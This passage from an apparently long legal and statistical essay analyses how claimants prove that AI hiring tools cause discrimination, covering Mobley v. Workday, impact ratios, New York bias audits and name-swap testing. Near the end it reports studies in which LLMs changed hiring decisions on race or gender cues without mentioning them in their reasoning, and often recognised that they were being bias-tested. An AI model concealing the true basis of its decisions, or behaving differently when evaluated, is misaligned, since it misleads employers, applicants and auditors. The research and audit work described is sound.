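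The more narrowly a court requires claimants to define the practice, down to a single detail of the system, the closer it comes to making them identify the mechanism, which they are not supposed to need. For an opaque system, the most workable definition is usually the model's score as the employer uses it for the jobs at issue. That definition is specific enough to test without looking inside the system. It is harder to maintain when one lawsuit covers hundreds of employers, as Mobley's does.

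### Mobley v. Workday: from one applicant to a collective

Derek Mobley studied finance at Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. According to a federal judge's ruling in his case, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (Lin, 2024), he alleged that since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening tools and had been rejected every time. He applied for one at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later.

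Mobley's first complaint failed in January 2024, partly because it did not adequately identify a specific employment practice that caused a disparity, according to Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. He filed again, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin accepted "the use of algorithmic decision-making tools to screen applicants" as the practice. She inferred a possible causal link from the number of rejections, their timing and the allegation that Workday had trained its systems on biased data. One man's rejections are weak evidence of a group disparity because they don't show how anyone else fared. But when a court decides whether to dismiss a complaint, it takes the allegations as true and considers only whether they make a plausible claim.

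The same ruling settled, for now, how a provider can be liable. Title VII and the federal laws on age and disability define an employer to include "any agent of" an employer. Lin reasoned that employers cannot escape liability by delegating a traditional function such as hiring, and held that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday was their agent. She rejected his alternative theory that Workday was an employment agency and dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination.

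Under this theory, the practice a plaintiff has to name depends on whom they sue. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age and refuses to interview the older ones, the maker of the spreadsheet is not liable. Workday could be liable if, as Mobley alleged, its software takes part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. Mobley therefore has to name something that Workday's software does beyond carrying out its customers' instructions.

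In May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed as a collective action, which people must choose to join. Her reasoning appears in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). The practice was now Workday's "AI recommendation system", and the collective covered applicants aged 40 and over since September 2020 to whom that system had denied a recommendation. An applicant had to meet three conditions:

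1. Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
2. The result was not a recommendation to hire.
3. Workday's software passed that result to the employer or rejected the applicant automatically.

This definition left much unresolved. One of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin told the parties to work out whether anything less than "strong" counts as a denied recommendation.

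Workday objected that there was no uniform practice, because each employer decides whether to switch on the AI features. Lin answered by including only people whose applications the AI had processed. Workday also argued that the effect of a second tool, which Mobley said learned from a company's existing staff, would depend on who already worked there. Lin responded by comparing Workday's customers to the regions of a national company. A company-wide policy may do more harm in some regions than in others, and claimants can still prove its net effect with statistics.

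The comparison is partly reasonable, but a national company has one management that answers for every region. Workday's customers are separate employers with their own settings, jobs and applicants, and an average across them could hide harm to older applicants at one company if the tool helps them at another. Lin did not resolve this problem. The standard at this stage was lenient because the only consequence was a notice inviting people to join, and she left Workday free to show later that its system does not operate in a unified way. In July 2025 she also included applicants processed by HiredScore, a product that Workday said it had acquired later and that used different algorithms.

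### The 2026 rulings and the fight over class certification

Workday spent the first half of 2026 trying to narrow the case. HR Dive reported that Lin rejected its argument that the federal age law protects employees but not job applicants. Bussing dates the order to 6 March in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* and sums up its significance as "not much, carry on". In July Lin refused to let Workday take the question straight to an appeals court, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* case page.

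Her ruling of 22 June matters more for providers. Workday had argued that under California law it could be liable as an agent only if its customers were liable too. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, Lin held that an agent is directly liable for its own actions on an employer's behalf. It was enough that Workday allegedly designed and ran the tools from its California headquarters, even where applicants lived elsewhere. She dismissed one plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and struck out a theory about Workday's own hiring because the plaintiffs did not have permission to add them.

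Lin also let one plaintiff proceed with a disability claim based on "proxy indicators". Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) gives the example of gaps in an employment history. This plaintiff has chosen to allege part of the mechanism and will presumably have to support that allegation with evidence. Workday told Claims Journal that the claims are false, that its technology looks only at job qualifications, and that it rigorously tests its products to confirm they do not harm protected groups.

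On 14 September the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action, according to a Reuters report relayed by Dayton's BIN 1340 in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). They now claim that Workday's tools disproportionately harm women as well as Black, older and disabled applicants. They also claim that Workday trains its AI on data about employers' existing workforces, which could reproduce old biases. Workday disputes this. The training allegation would help explain a disparity, but it could also hurt the plaintiffs' bid for certification, because a tool that learns from each employer's own staff may behave differently at each employer.

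Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings Workday made in reply on 10 November. One opposes the class action, and the other asks Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and makes three arguments relevant to the practice and its effects.

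The first is that there is no single practice. The plaintiffs challenge Candidate Skills Match along with two other features: Spotlight, which measures how well an application matches a vacancy, and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two different companies built the three features and trained them on different data, and that each customer switches them on and configures them. If that is right, this looks like a poor case for the 1991 exception, since anyone can study the three features separately. The plaintiffs could respond by treating each feature as its own practice, with its own class and statistics. But that would not answer Workday's point about configuration, because they would still have to show that Spotlight, for example, does much the same thing for every customer.

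Workday's second argument is that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation. It adds that the expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages. The lack of a causation opinion need not defeat certification, where the main issue is whether the class members can prove their case together. It would be a serious gap at trial, because one of the three things a claimant must show is that the practice causes the disparity. Lin suggested in 2025 that the parties could use graduation years in place of missing ages to identify people to notify, and an expert might try the same in the statistical analysis.

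Workday's third argument is that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This seems to me the weakest of the three as evidence about the software's effect. People who join a lawsuit over rejections will mostly report rejections, whatever software the employer used. Most applications fail anyway. Dayton's BIN 1340 reports the plaintiffs' figures, taken from a Workday witness, of more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers in 2024, or about thirteen applications per offer. A useful comparison would look at whether older or Black applicants fared worse, relative to others, at employers that had enabled a challenged feature than at those that had not, but the declarations cannot provide the success rates needed for that.

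The same figures are a bigger problem for the age collective. If many of its members applied only to employers that had not enabled a feature, Workday's AI never scored them, so they do not meet the first condition of Lin's definition. Workday claims there is "no evidence" that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of those who joined.

Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she refuses to treat the features as one practice, applicants could still sue over a single feature at a single employer, where the practice would be easier to define and test. But they would first have to find out which software had scored them, and Claims Journal reports that many applicants do not know when an employer uses AI.

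## Proving a group disparity with statistics

After naming the practice, the claimant must prove that the protected group fares worse under it. The evidence is usually statistical, and it has to address both how large the gap is and whether it could be due to chance. Both answers depend on which people the parties compare.

### The size of the gap

The simplest measure of size is the impact ratio:

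> impact ratio = protected group's selection rate ÷ comparison group's selection rate

Suppose the retailer's software screens 600 applicants from group A and 400 from group B for the same job. It selects 180 people from A (30%) and 84 from B (21%). The impact ratio is 21 ÷ 30, or 0.70.

US enforcement agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. This "four-fifths rule" comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. It is not the legal standard for discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has called it "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues note in *Auditing the Audits* (2025).

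The federal government is now abandoning the guidelines. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that they adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The Office of Personnel Management removed references to them from its rules on 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. The EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive guidelines in November, with effect from January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Rescission would leave Title VII in place, and experts could still calculate the ratio. Courts would lose an official benchmark, although it doesn't account for how many people applied.

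### Whether the gap could be chance

A significance test takes the numbers into account. The usual test for two selection rates assumes that group membership made no difference and asks how far apart the rates would then tend to fall:

> z = (a − b) ÷ √[ p(1 − p)(1/m + 1/n) ]

Here *a* and *b* are the selection rates of the two groups, *m* and *n* are their numbers of applicants, and *p* is the selection rate for all applicants. The denominator is the gap's standard deviation, a measure of how much the gap would vary by chance. At the retailer, *p* is 264 ÷ 1,000, or 26.4%, which makes the standard deviation 2.85 percentage points. The nine-point gap is therefore about 3.2 standard deviations. If group membership made no difference to selection, a gap in either direction at least this large would appear less than twice in 1,000 tries.

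The Supreme Court gave lawyers a benchmark in *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about the shortage of Mexican Americans on a Texas county's grand juries. It said that a difference of more than "two or three standard deviations" in a large sample makes the assumption of random selection suspect. Chance alone produces a difference of at least two standard deviations about 5% of the time, and at least three about 0.3% of the time.

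The ratio and the test can disagree, as they do when the number of applicants changes:

| Applicants (A, B) | Selected (A, B) | Impact ratio | z | 95% range for the underlying gap | Extra B selections needed to match A's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600, 400 | 180, 84 | 0.70 | 3.2 | 4 to 14 points | 36 |
| 60, 40 | 18, 8 | 0.67 | 1.1 | −7 to 27 points | 4 |
| 60,000, 40,000 | 18,000, 11,600 | 0.97 | 3.4 | 0.4 to 1.6 points | 400 |

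With 1,000 applicants, the gap is large and hard to attribute to chance. This does not show that the software caused the gap, since the two groups may have differed in other ways.

With 100 applicants, the ratio is slightly worse, but a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in four. Two more selections from group B would have raised the ratio to 0.83, above the four-fifths line. The software could still be biased, because the data fit a 27-point disadvantage for group B about as well as a seven-point advantage. Even selecting 20 of 100 applicants from one group and 30 of 100 from the other gives a z of only 1.6. A small employer can therefore use a harmful tool for years without producing enough data to prove the harm.

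With 100,000 applicants, the one-percentage-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. It is too small to be flagged under the four-fifths rule, although 400 more people from group B would have been selected at group A's rate. US courts have disagreed about whether a statistically significant gap must also be big enough to matter in practice. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), about 1.3% of Black police officers failed a hair test for drugs, more than four times the rate for white officers (0.3%), but the impact ratio calculated from pass rates was 0.99. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the officers did not also have to show practical significance.

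The retailer's software may involve no chance at all, because many scoring models give the same application the same score every time. The test measures how far the result departs from what would be expected if the 264 selections had been made at random, without regard to group. A high z is fairly strong evidence against such random selection, but it does not give the probability that the employer is innocent.

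### Courts that set no threshold

Courts in the EU and the UK often decide whether a disparity is too large without using a fixed threshold. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) found that EU law avoids strict statistical thresholds. How much disparity is too much depends on the kind of harm, whether it falls on a minority, and whether it reflects a wider injustice in the country concerned. National courts work out the details case by case. They have not always used statistics, and when they have, they have used contradictory measures.

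A British rule required employees to have two years' service before they could claim unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this requirement, giving an impact ratio of 0.89, comfortably above four-fifths. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice thought these figures did not on their face show a considerable difference, but said a smaller gap could count if it persisted over a long period. The following year, the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, accepted the disparity by a majority but found the rule justified.

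British courts have accepted even weaker statistical evidence. In *London Underground v Edwards* (1998), all 2,023 male train operators and 20 of the 21 women could work a new roster. The exception was Edwards, a single mother. The Court of Appeal upheld her claim, partly because the tribunal was entitled to use the common knowledge that women are more likely than men to be raising children alone.

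Claimants lose that kind of help when a model is opaque, because nobody knows what the software responds to and a judge has no common knowledge to supplement thin statistics. Wachter and colleagues argue that algorithms undermine a system that has relied on people noticing discrimination intuitively, so judges need more consistent statistical evidence. A claimant need not explain the disadvantage, but one who cannot will usually need stronger statistics. The Essop claimants had them, with a minority-ethnic pass rate only about 40% of the white rate.

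*Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* also describes the UK threshold for proving liability as lower than the American one. A low threshold is harder on employers when they use software, because almost any two groups will show some small difference in a large data set. Justifying those differences could become a heavy burden unless tribunals ask whether a gap is large enough to be a "particular disadvantage".

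### Choosing whom to compare

The choice of comparison can decide a case. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the federal government accused a suburban St. Louis district of intentionally discriminating against Black teachers. Over two school years, the district hired 405 teachers, 15 of them Black. There was no clear evidence of how many applicants were Black, so the Supreme Court compared the district's hiring with the local supply of teachers.

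If *n* is the number of hires and *s* is the group's share of the labor supply, the expected number of hires from the group is *ns*, and its standard deviation is √[ *ns*(1 − *s*) ]. Black teachers made up 15.4% of the supply if it included the city of St. Louis and 5.7% if it did not. With the city included, the expected number of Black teachers hired was about 62, and the district hired 15, a shortfall of more than six standard deviations. Without the city, the expected number was 23, and the shortfall was less than two standard deviations.

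The district wanted to leave the city out of the comparison because the city's schools were trying to keep a teaching staff that was half Black, which might have drawn Black teachers away from the suburbs. Justice Stevens replied that a third of the district's new teachers lived in the city. He also reported a law clerk's calculation that even the smaller shortfall had only about a 5% chance of arising at random. That figure seems to count only shortfalls, and including equally large surpluses would roughly double it. The majority sent the case back for the trial court to decide whether the comparison should include the city.

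When software scores job applications, the employer can record every one, so the claimant may not have to guess who applied. The applicant pool can still be misleading if some people don't apply because they expect rejection, or if it combines applicants for different jobs.

Suppose the retailer is hiring for two jobs. Its software selects 50% of applicants from each group for the first job and 10% from each group for the second. In group A, 400 people apply for the first job and 100 for the second. In group B, 100 apply for the first and 400 for the second.

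| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| First job | 200 of 400 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Second job | 10 of 100 (10%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| Both jobs | 210 of 500 (42%) | 90 of 500 (18%) |

The two jobs combined have an impact ratio of 0.43 and a z of about 8.3. Both figures look far worse than those in the original hiring example, yet neither job has any disparity on its own. A larger sample would make the misleading result look even more certain.

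Pooling applicants across jobs can also hide a real disadvantage. If the groups were reversed, 80% of B would apply for the first job and 80% of A for the second. The software might select 50% of A's applicants and 40% of B's for the first job, and 10% of A's and 5% of B's for the second. Group B would then do worse in both jobs, but its overall selection rate would be 33%, against 18% for A.

Wachter and colleagues propose a measure to deal with this, called conditional demographic disparity. It compares a group's share of the people rejected with its share of the people selected, among people who are alike in some relevant respect. In the table, group B makes up 59% of all rejections and 30% of all selections, which suggests a disparity. The disparity disappears when each job is considered separately, because group B makes up 20% of both rejections and selections for the first job and 80%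 of both for the second.

That settles the matter only if the claimant is challenging how the software chose among applicants for each job. If the software had also steered people from group B towards the second job, the steering would be a separate practice, and comparing applicants within each job would not reveal it.

### Controls that hide the effect

When several differences between applicants matter at once, analysts use regression. A simple version is:

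> S = k + gB + c₁X₁ + c₂X₂ + … + error

*S* is 1 for an applicant who is selected and 0 for one who is not. *B* is 1 for members of group B and 0 for everyone else. The *X*s are controls, such as the job or years of experience, and the computer finds the values of *k*, *g* and the *c*s that fit the data best. The key number is *g*, the gap that remains between the groups when applicants have the same controls. With no controls, *g* is the difference in selection rates, which is −0.09 in the original hiring example. In the two-job example, *g* is −0.24 with no controls and zero once the analyst controls for the job. Courts can read *g* divided by its standard error in the same way as z.

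In *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), a case about the pay of Black farm advisers in North Carolina, the Supreme Court held that a regression can be good evidence without including every measurable factor. Omitting a factor normally makes the regression less persuasive but not inadmissible. Defendants therefore usually suggest more controls, some of which may hide the effect the claimant is complaining about.

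In *Griggs*, an expert who controlled for having a high school diploma would have compared Black graduates with white graduates and found no effect of Duke Power's diploma rule, because every graduate satisfied it.

The same mistake is easier to miss with a model. If the retailer rejects everyone who scores below 70, a regression that controls for the score will find no racial disparity at this step, however biased the scores are. Controlling for employment gaps will remove from the estimate any disparity the model produces by penalising those gaps. In a study of internal promotions, controlling for ratings by the retailer's managers is also risky, because the managers may have rated one group unfairly.

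A control variable is usually safe to include if it describes something outside the challenged practice that the employer could take into account anyway, such as the job someone applied for or a licence the law requires for that job. In *Hazelwood*, all the justices thought it right to compare the district's staff with qualified teachers rather than with its pupils.

*Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law* expresses the general idea by splitting the information about each person into protected features and legitimate ones. Under what it calls conditional statistical parity, the average prediction for people with the same legitimate features must not depend on their protected group:

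> E[ prediction | legitimate, protected ] = E[ prediction | legitimate ]

The equation is exact, but somebody still has to decide which features are legitimate, and that is a legal question.

Experience is a difficult case. Suppose the nine-point gap shrinks to three when the retailer's expert controls for years spent in shop work. The retailer will argue that the other six points reflect real differences between the applicants. The claimant will answer that scoring applicants higher for shop experience disadvantages group B, and that the retailer must justify doing so. If the tribunal accepts the control without question, the retailer benefits from a justification it has not proved. The experts would do better to report both figures, so that the tribunal can see how much of the case depends on whether experience matters for the job.

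### What New York City's bias audits contain

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required some employers to publish impact ratios for automated tools that replace or substantially assist human discretion in hiring and promotion. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the world's first law of its kind for commercial products. An employer must have an independent auditor test the tool every year, post a summary of the results online and notify candidates. The audits cover race and sex but not age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply.

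Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year searching for these audits and found 116, in 44 reports, published by early November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although nearly all of those companies use applicant-tracking software, according to an industry survey. Employers have wide latitude to decide whether their tools fall under the law, so an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or concluded that the law did not apply. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem.

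Of the 116 audits, 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together. Each audit reports many ratios, some for small groups, and a few will be low by chance. Comparing every group with the most successful one can lower the ratios further, because that group's success rate may be high partly by chance. The 53% figure therefore does not show that half of the tools are discriminatory. In an earlier collection of 13 reports, 96% of the 386 ratios were above 0.8.

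The auditors calculated the ratio in different ways. The law compares each group's rate with that of the group with the highest rate, so the ratio can never exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

### Missing data and small groups

In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and several audits had more applicants with missing information than without. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If *s* people out of *n* known applicants from a group were selected, and the group might also include up to *x* applicants of unknown race, its true selection rate lies between two extremes:

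> s ÷ (n + x) ≤ true rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

In the hiring example, 84 of 400 known applicants from group B were selected. If there are another 100 applicants whose group is unknown, B's rate could be from 16.8% to 36.8%. If A's rate stays at 30%, the impact ratio could be from 0.56 to 1.23.

By this method, 70% of the ratios in the New York audits could really have been below 0.8. This worst case assumes that all the missing applicants belong to whichever group is being examined. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

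An employer can narrow the range because it knows whom it selected, even when it does not know their race. If it selected 25 of the 100 applicants whose race is unknown, B's rate must lie between 17.7% and 25.6%. With A's rate unchanged, the ratio is then between 0.59 and 0.85. A claimant should therefore ask for the selection outcomes of applicants whose race is unknown. The audits do not help prove an age disparity, and the plaintiffs' data in the Workday case contain no ages either.

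Federal policy may make the gaps worse. In July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers give the race and sex of their staff (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). The agency argued that it does not need the data to enforce the law. A second plan on its agenda would end the duty to keep records that allow analysis of selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity. This would hurt a claimant challenging screening software more than losing the annual reports, which cover employees but not rejected applicants.

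New York lets an auditor leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and audits often omit Native Hawaiians, Pacific Islanders and Native Americans for this reason. The exclusion makes sense for an employer with 500 applicants, where 2% is ten people. But in a pool of 100,000, it also excludes a group of 1,900, which is more than enough people for a significance test. A threshold based on the number of people in the group would exclude only the unreliable ratios.

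### Flattering tests and changing models

Wachter and colleagues warn that flexible legal standards let organisations choose whichever measure of fairness suits them. The New York law can allow this even when auditors follow its rules. For a tool that produces scores, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample, but employers can use a different cut-off. If 250 of 500 applicants in each group score above the median, the audit's ratio is 1.00. If the employer then interviews only the top 100 scorers, 70 from group A and 30 from group B, the ratio of the groups' interview rates is 0.43.

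Auditors have even more freedom in choosing data. Three-quarters of the audit reports used records of real applicants, but the law lets auditors pool records from several employers, so a company can post an audit that contains little or none of its own data. Gerchick and colleagues found that reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington for tools made by HireVue appeared to include results from the same analyses.

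Another 16% of reports used test data. One such data set produced equal selection rates for every group. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the results don't measure how the tool scores real people.

Changes to the model make the record harder to interpret. The audits often gave no version number, so Gerchick and colleagues could not tell whether a changed ratio in 2024 reflected a new tool or new applicants. An employer might also argue that each update is a separate practice. If the 1,000 applicants in the hiring example are split evenly among four versions with the same selection rates, z falls from 3.2 to about 1.6 for each version. No version would meet the *Castaneda* benchmark alone, although the combined evidence is just as strong. The sensible approach is to compare groups within each version and then combine the results, which avoids mixing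 different models while keeping the large sample.

### Enforcement in New York

New York City has done little to catch poor audits. In a December 2025 review of enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection from July 2023 to June 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When state auditors made test calls to the city's 311 hotline about automated hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department.

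The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential problems. They also reported that city officials had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The department accepted most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. It can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

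WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since become more aggressive in general, with more money and staff under a commissioner who came from the Federal Trade Commission. Stricter enforcement should produce more audits with fewer errors. But an employer could still comply with an audit that uses pooled data and a median score, so a rejected applicant would need that employer's own records, broken down by job, model version and cut-off.

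## Proving that the system causes the disparity when interpretability cannot say how

The retailer's records may show that Black applicants fare worse without showing that the model is responsible. To test whether it is, an expert can change one detail of an application and run it through the model again, as many times as needed. This wouldn't work with a human manager, who would remember the first attempt. The expert can also compare what happens to applicants when the retailer uses the model and when it doesn't. These are called black-box tests because they don't require looking inside the system.

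What a test proves depends on what the tester changes:

> sensitivity to a group signal = selection rate with signal A − selection rate with signal B, for the same applications
>
> effect on the gap = gap between the groups with the system − gap between the groups without it

*On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning* (Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, 2022) defines the effect of group membership as P(selected | do(A = 1)) − P(selected | do(A = 0)), where "do" means that the tester sets the group instead of observing it. Nobody can change an applicant's race, so testers change a signal of it, such as a name. This test bears mainly on direct discrimination. Indirect discrimination law concerns what a practice does to the groups as they are, including any differences in schooling or work history, so it requires the practice's effect on the gap between their selection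 rates.

### Changing the name

A name test has four steps:

1. Collect realistic applications, and fix the model version, instructions and settings that the employer uses.
2. Make two copies of each application that differ only in the name.
3. Run each copy separately, and more than once if the output varies.
4. Count the pairs in which the two copies get different outcomes.

Pairs with matching outcomes reveal nothing about which group the model favours. If *b* is the number of pairs in which only the white name succeeds, and *c* the number in which only the Black name does, the usual statistic is McNemar's:

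> χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo judged 24,024 pairs, favouring only the white name in 953 (*b*) and only the other name in 443 (*c*). The difference of 510 pairs gives the 2.12-point gap in favour of white names. McNemar's statistic is about 186, and by chance alone it would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time.

The name changed the outcome in 1,396 pairs, nearly three times the net difference. A small overall gap can therefore hide many individual decisions that depended on the name, including some that went in the opposite direction.

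In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) gave four models CVs with Indian surnames, some associated with the Scheduled Castes and Tribes, groups that India's constitution protects. They found no statistically significant difference between the groups, yet one model scored the same IT candidate 55 as "Pooja Nadar" and 78 as "Pooja Duraisamy". Roy and colleagues picked out such examples afterwards, so they are weak evidence of discrimination by caste. The difference might come from run-to-run variation, which a tester needs repeated runs to rule out, or from that particular surname, which requires testing many names per group.

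A convincing name test shows that the model responds to the racial signal in names, which is good evidence that race was a reason for the treatment. It can't show how much of the retailer's ten-point gap is due to the names, because real applicants differ in more than their names.

The retailer may still be discriminating indirectly even if swapping names makes no difference. For example, a model that marks down gaps in employment may reject more Black applicants whatever names are on their CVs. The order of applications could also matter. Roy and colleagues found that all four models picked the stronger of two CVs more often when it came second. An employer that fed CVs to such a model in alphabetical order could disadvantage groups whose surnames cluster at one end of the alphabet, and a name test that shuffled the order would not detect this.

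Removing names from applications doesn't rule out discrimination either. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* explains that in UK law, using a feature that corresponds exactly to a protected characteristic, as pregnancy does to sex, can also be direct discrimination. Attendance at a historically Black college corresponds only partly to race, so it doesn't meet this test, but a model may still respond to it.

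### What recent hiring audits found

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether instructions not to discriminate still work under realistic conditions. In a simple test using real CVs with altered names and an anti-bias instruction, the models showed almost no racial gap. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The gap for the model Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when limited to yes-or-no answers.

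Every gap favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Some of the added text praised diversity, but removing those phrases made little difference. Asking the models to write out their reasoning first eliminated the racial gap, but it returned when Karvonen and Marks also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gap also appeared when the only signal of race was membership of a college's alumni network. The models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College over those linked to Georgetown or Emory.

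Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning by keyword and had another model read it, and found no justification that mentioned race or gender. They also looked at 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet had changed its decision when the demographic signal changed, and found no acknowledgement of the signal in its reasoning for any of them.

The later audit by Gao and colleagues also found that most models released since 2024 favoured women, with Claude 3 Haiku doing so by 5.80 points. The one model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured men by 1.92 points. The models gave one-word answers, so there was no reasoning to check.

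A tester who changes only the names on applications has to guess beforehand that names matter. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the guessing. A language model reads a small sample of applications and suggests details that might affect decisions. The software then writes versions of each application with and without each detail, runs them through the model being tested and compares the decisions using McNemar's test, with a stricter threshold to account for the number of details tested. It reports a detail only if the model's reasoning rarely cites it in the cases where the decision changed.

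In the hiring task, the unmentioned biases on race and gender all favoured Black or female candidates, by about 3 to 5 points. One model also favoured Spanish speakers by 4 points, a preference that could disadvantage some ethnic groups without any reference to ethnicity. For many combinations of model and detail, however, the written reasoning mentioned the detail too often for the bias to count as unmentioned. Written reasoning can therefore be useful evidence when it mentions race, but the absence of a mention proves little.

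The most recent evidence points to smaller effects. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) sent five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients. None of its 36 planned comparisons showed a reliable difference between groups. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points. Black names scored 0.047 points higher on a five-point rating scale, a difference too small to be statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

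Recent audits differ in their findings. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* found that six models gave women lower scores when the job advert used stereotypically masculine language, and gave non-white candidates lower scores when it contained coded exclusionary phrases. It traced the effect mainly to explicit labels of the candidate's group, which real applications seldom include.

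The results of these audits depend on the model, the instructions and the job advert, so they don't show that hiring models now favour Black applicants or that the problem has gone away. For the same reason, a published audit of the retailer's model is only weak evidence about the retailer's own system. Title VII and the Equality Act also protect white and male applicants, who could rely on many of these results.

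Models can also often detect that they are being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran asked them afterwards what a request was for. When the request showed one CV under four names, 89% of the answers called it a fairness or bias test. When the candidates also differed in quality, only 2% did. The models ranked all the identical CVs as tied, but they also tied CVs that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a racial preference. Testers should still use varied, realistic applications.

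### Comparing outcomes with and without the system

To measure the effect of using the model, a tester needs to know what would happen to real applicants without it. The simplest approach compares the gap before and after the retailer adopted it. Suppose the gap between white and Black interview rates rose from six points to ten. Before blaming the model, the tester should check stores that had not yet adopted it. If their gap rose from six points to eight over the same period, the model's estimated effect is two points:

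> (10 − 6) − (8 − 6) = 2

The estimate assumes that the gaps would have moved in parallel without the model, which may be wrong if, for example, only the adopting stores changed where they advertised. Comparisons between employers with and without a Workday feature have the same weakness.

Letting recruiters choose when to use the system also makes it harder to prove that the system causes a disparity. On the recruitment platform studied in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), recruiters decided for each job whether to look at the AI's recommendations, often based on how hard they thought the job would be to fill. If the gender gap was different in jobs where they used the AI, the difference might come from the jobs rather than the AI.

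Random assignment deals with this. The retailer could send a random tenth of applications straight to recruiters, whatever the model's score, and compare the gap in interview rates there with the gap among the rest. In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on 34,493 applications for a software job, randomly assigning applicants either to conventional screening or to a process that began with an AI interview. They did this without access to the interview system's internals. They were studying the quality of the candidates, not group disparities, but an employer could use the same design to measure both.

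A test for disparity that starts with completed interviews can miss part of the harm, because some applicants drop out before then. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned more than 3,000 applicants to different kinds of interview. About three-quarters of those invited to the AI interview never finished it, and women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview. Recruiters and a commercial AI tool then scored the same recorded interviews. Compared with the recruiters' shortlists, the AI's had a share of women over 10 percentage points higher and a share of under-represented racial minorities over 7 points higher. On these figures, a challenge to the AI's scoring would probably fail, but a claimant might have a case against the interview format.

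### Hiding the score from reviewers

When people make the final decision, the tester can find out whether the score affects it by scoring every application but showing reviewers the scores for only a random selection. In the earlier example of recruiters who read every application, showing the scores widened the gap from six points to ten.

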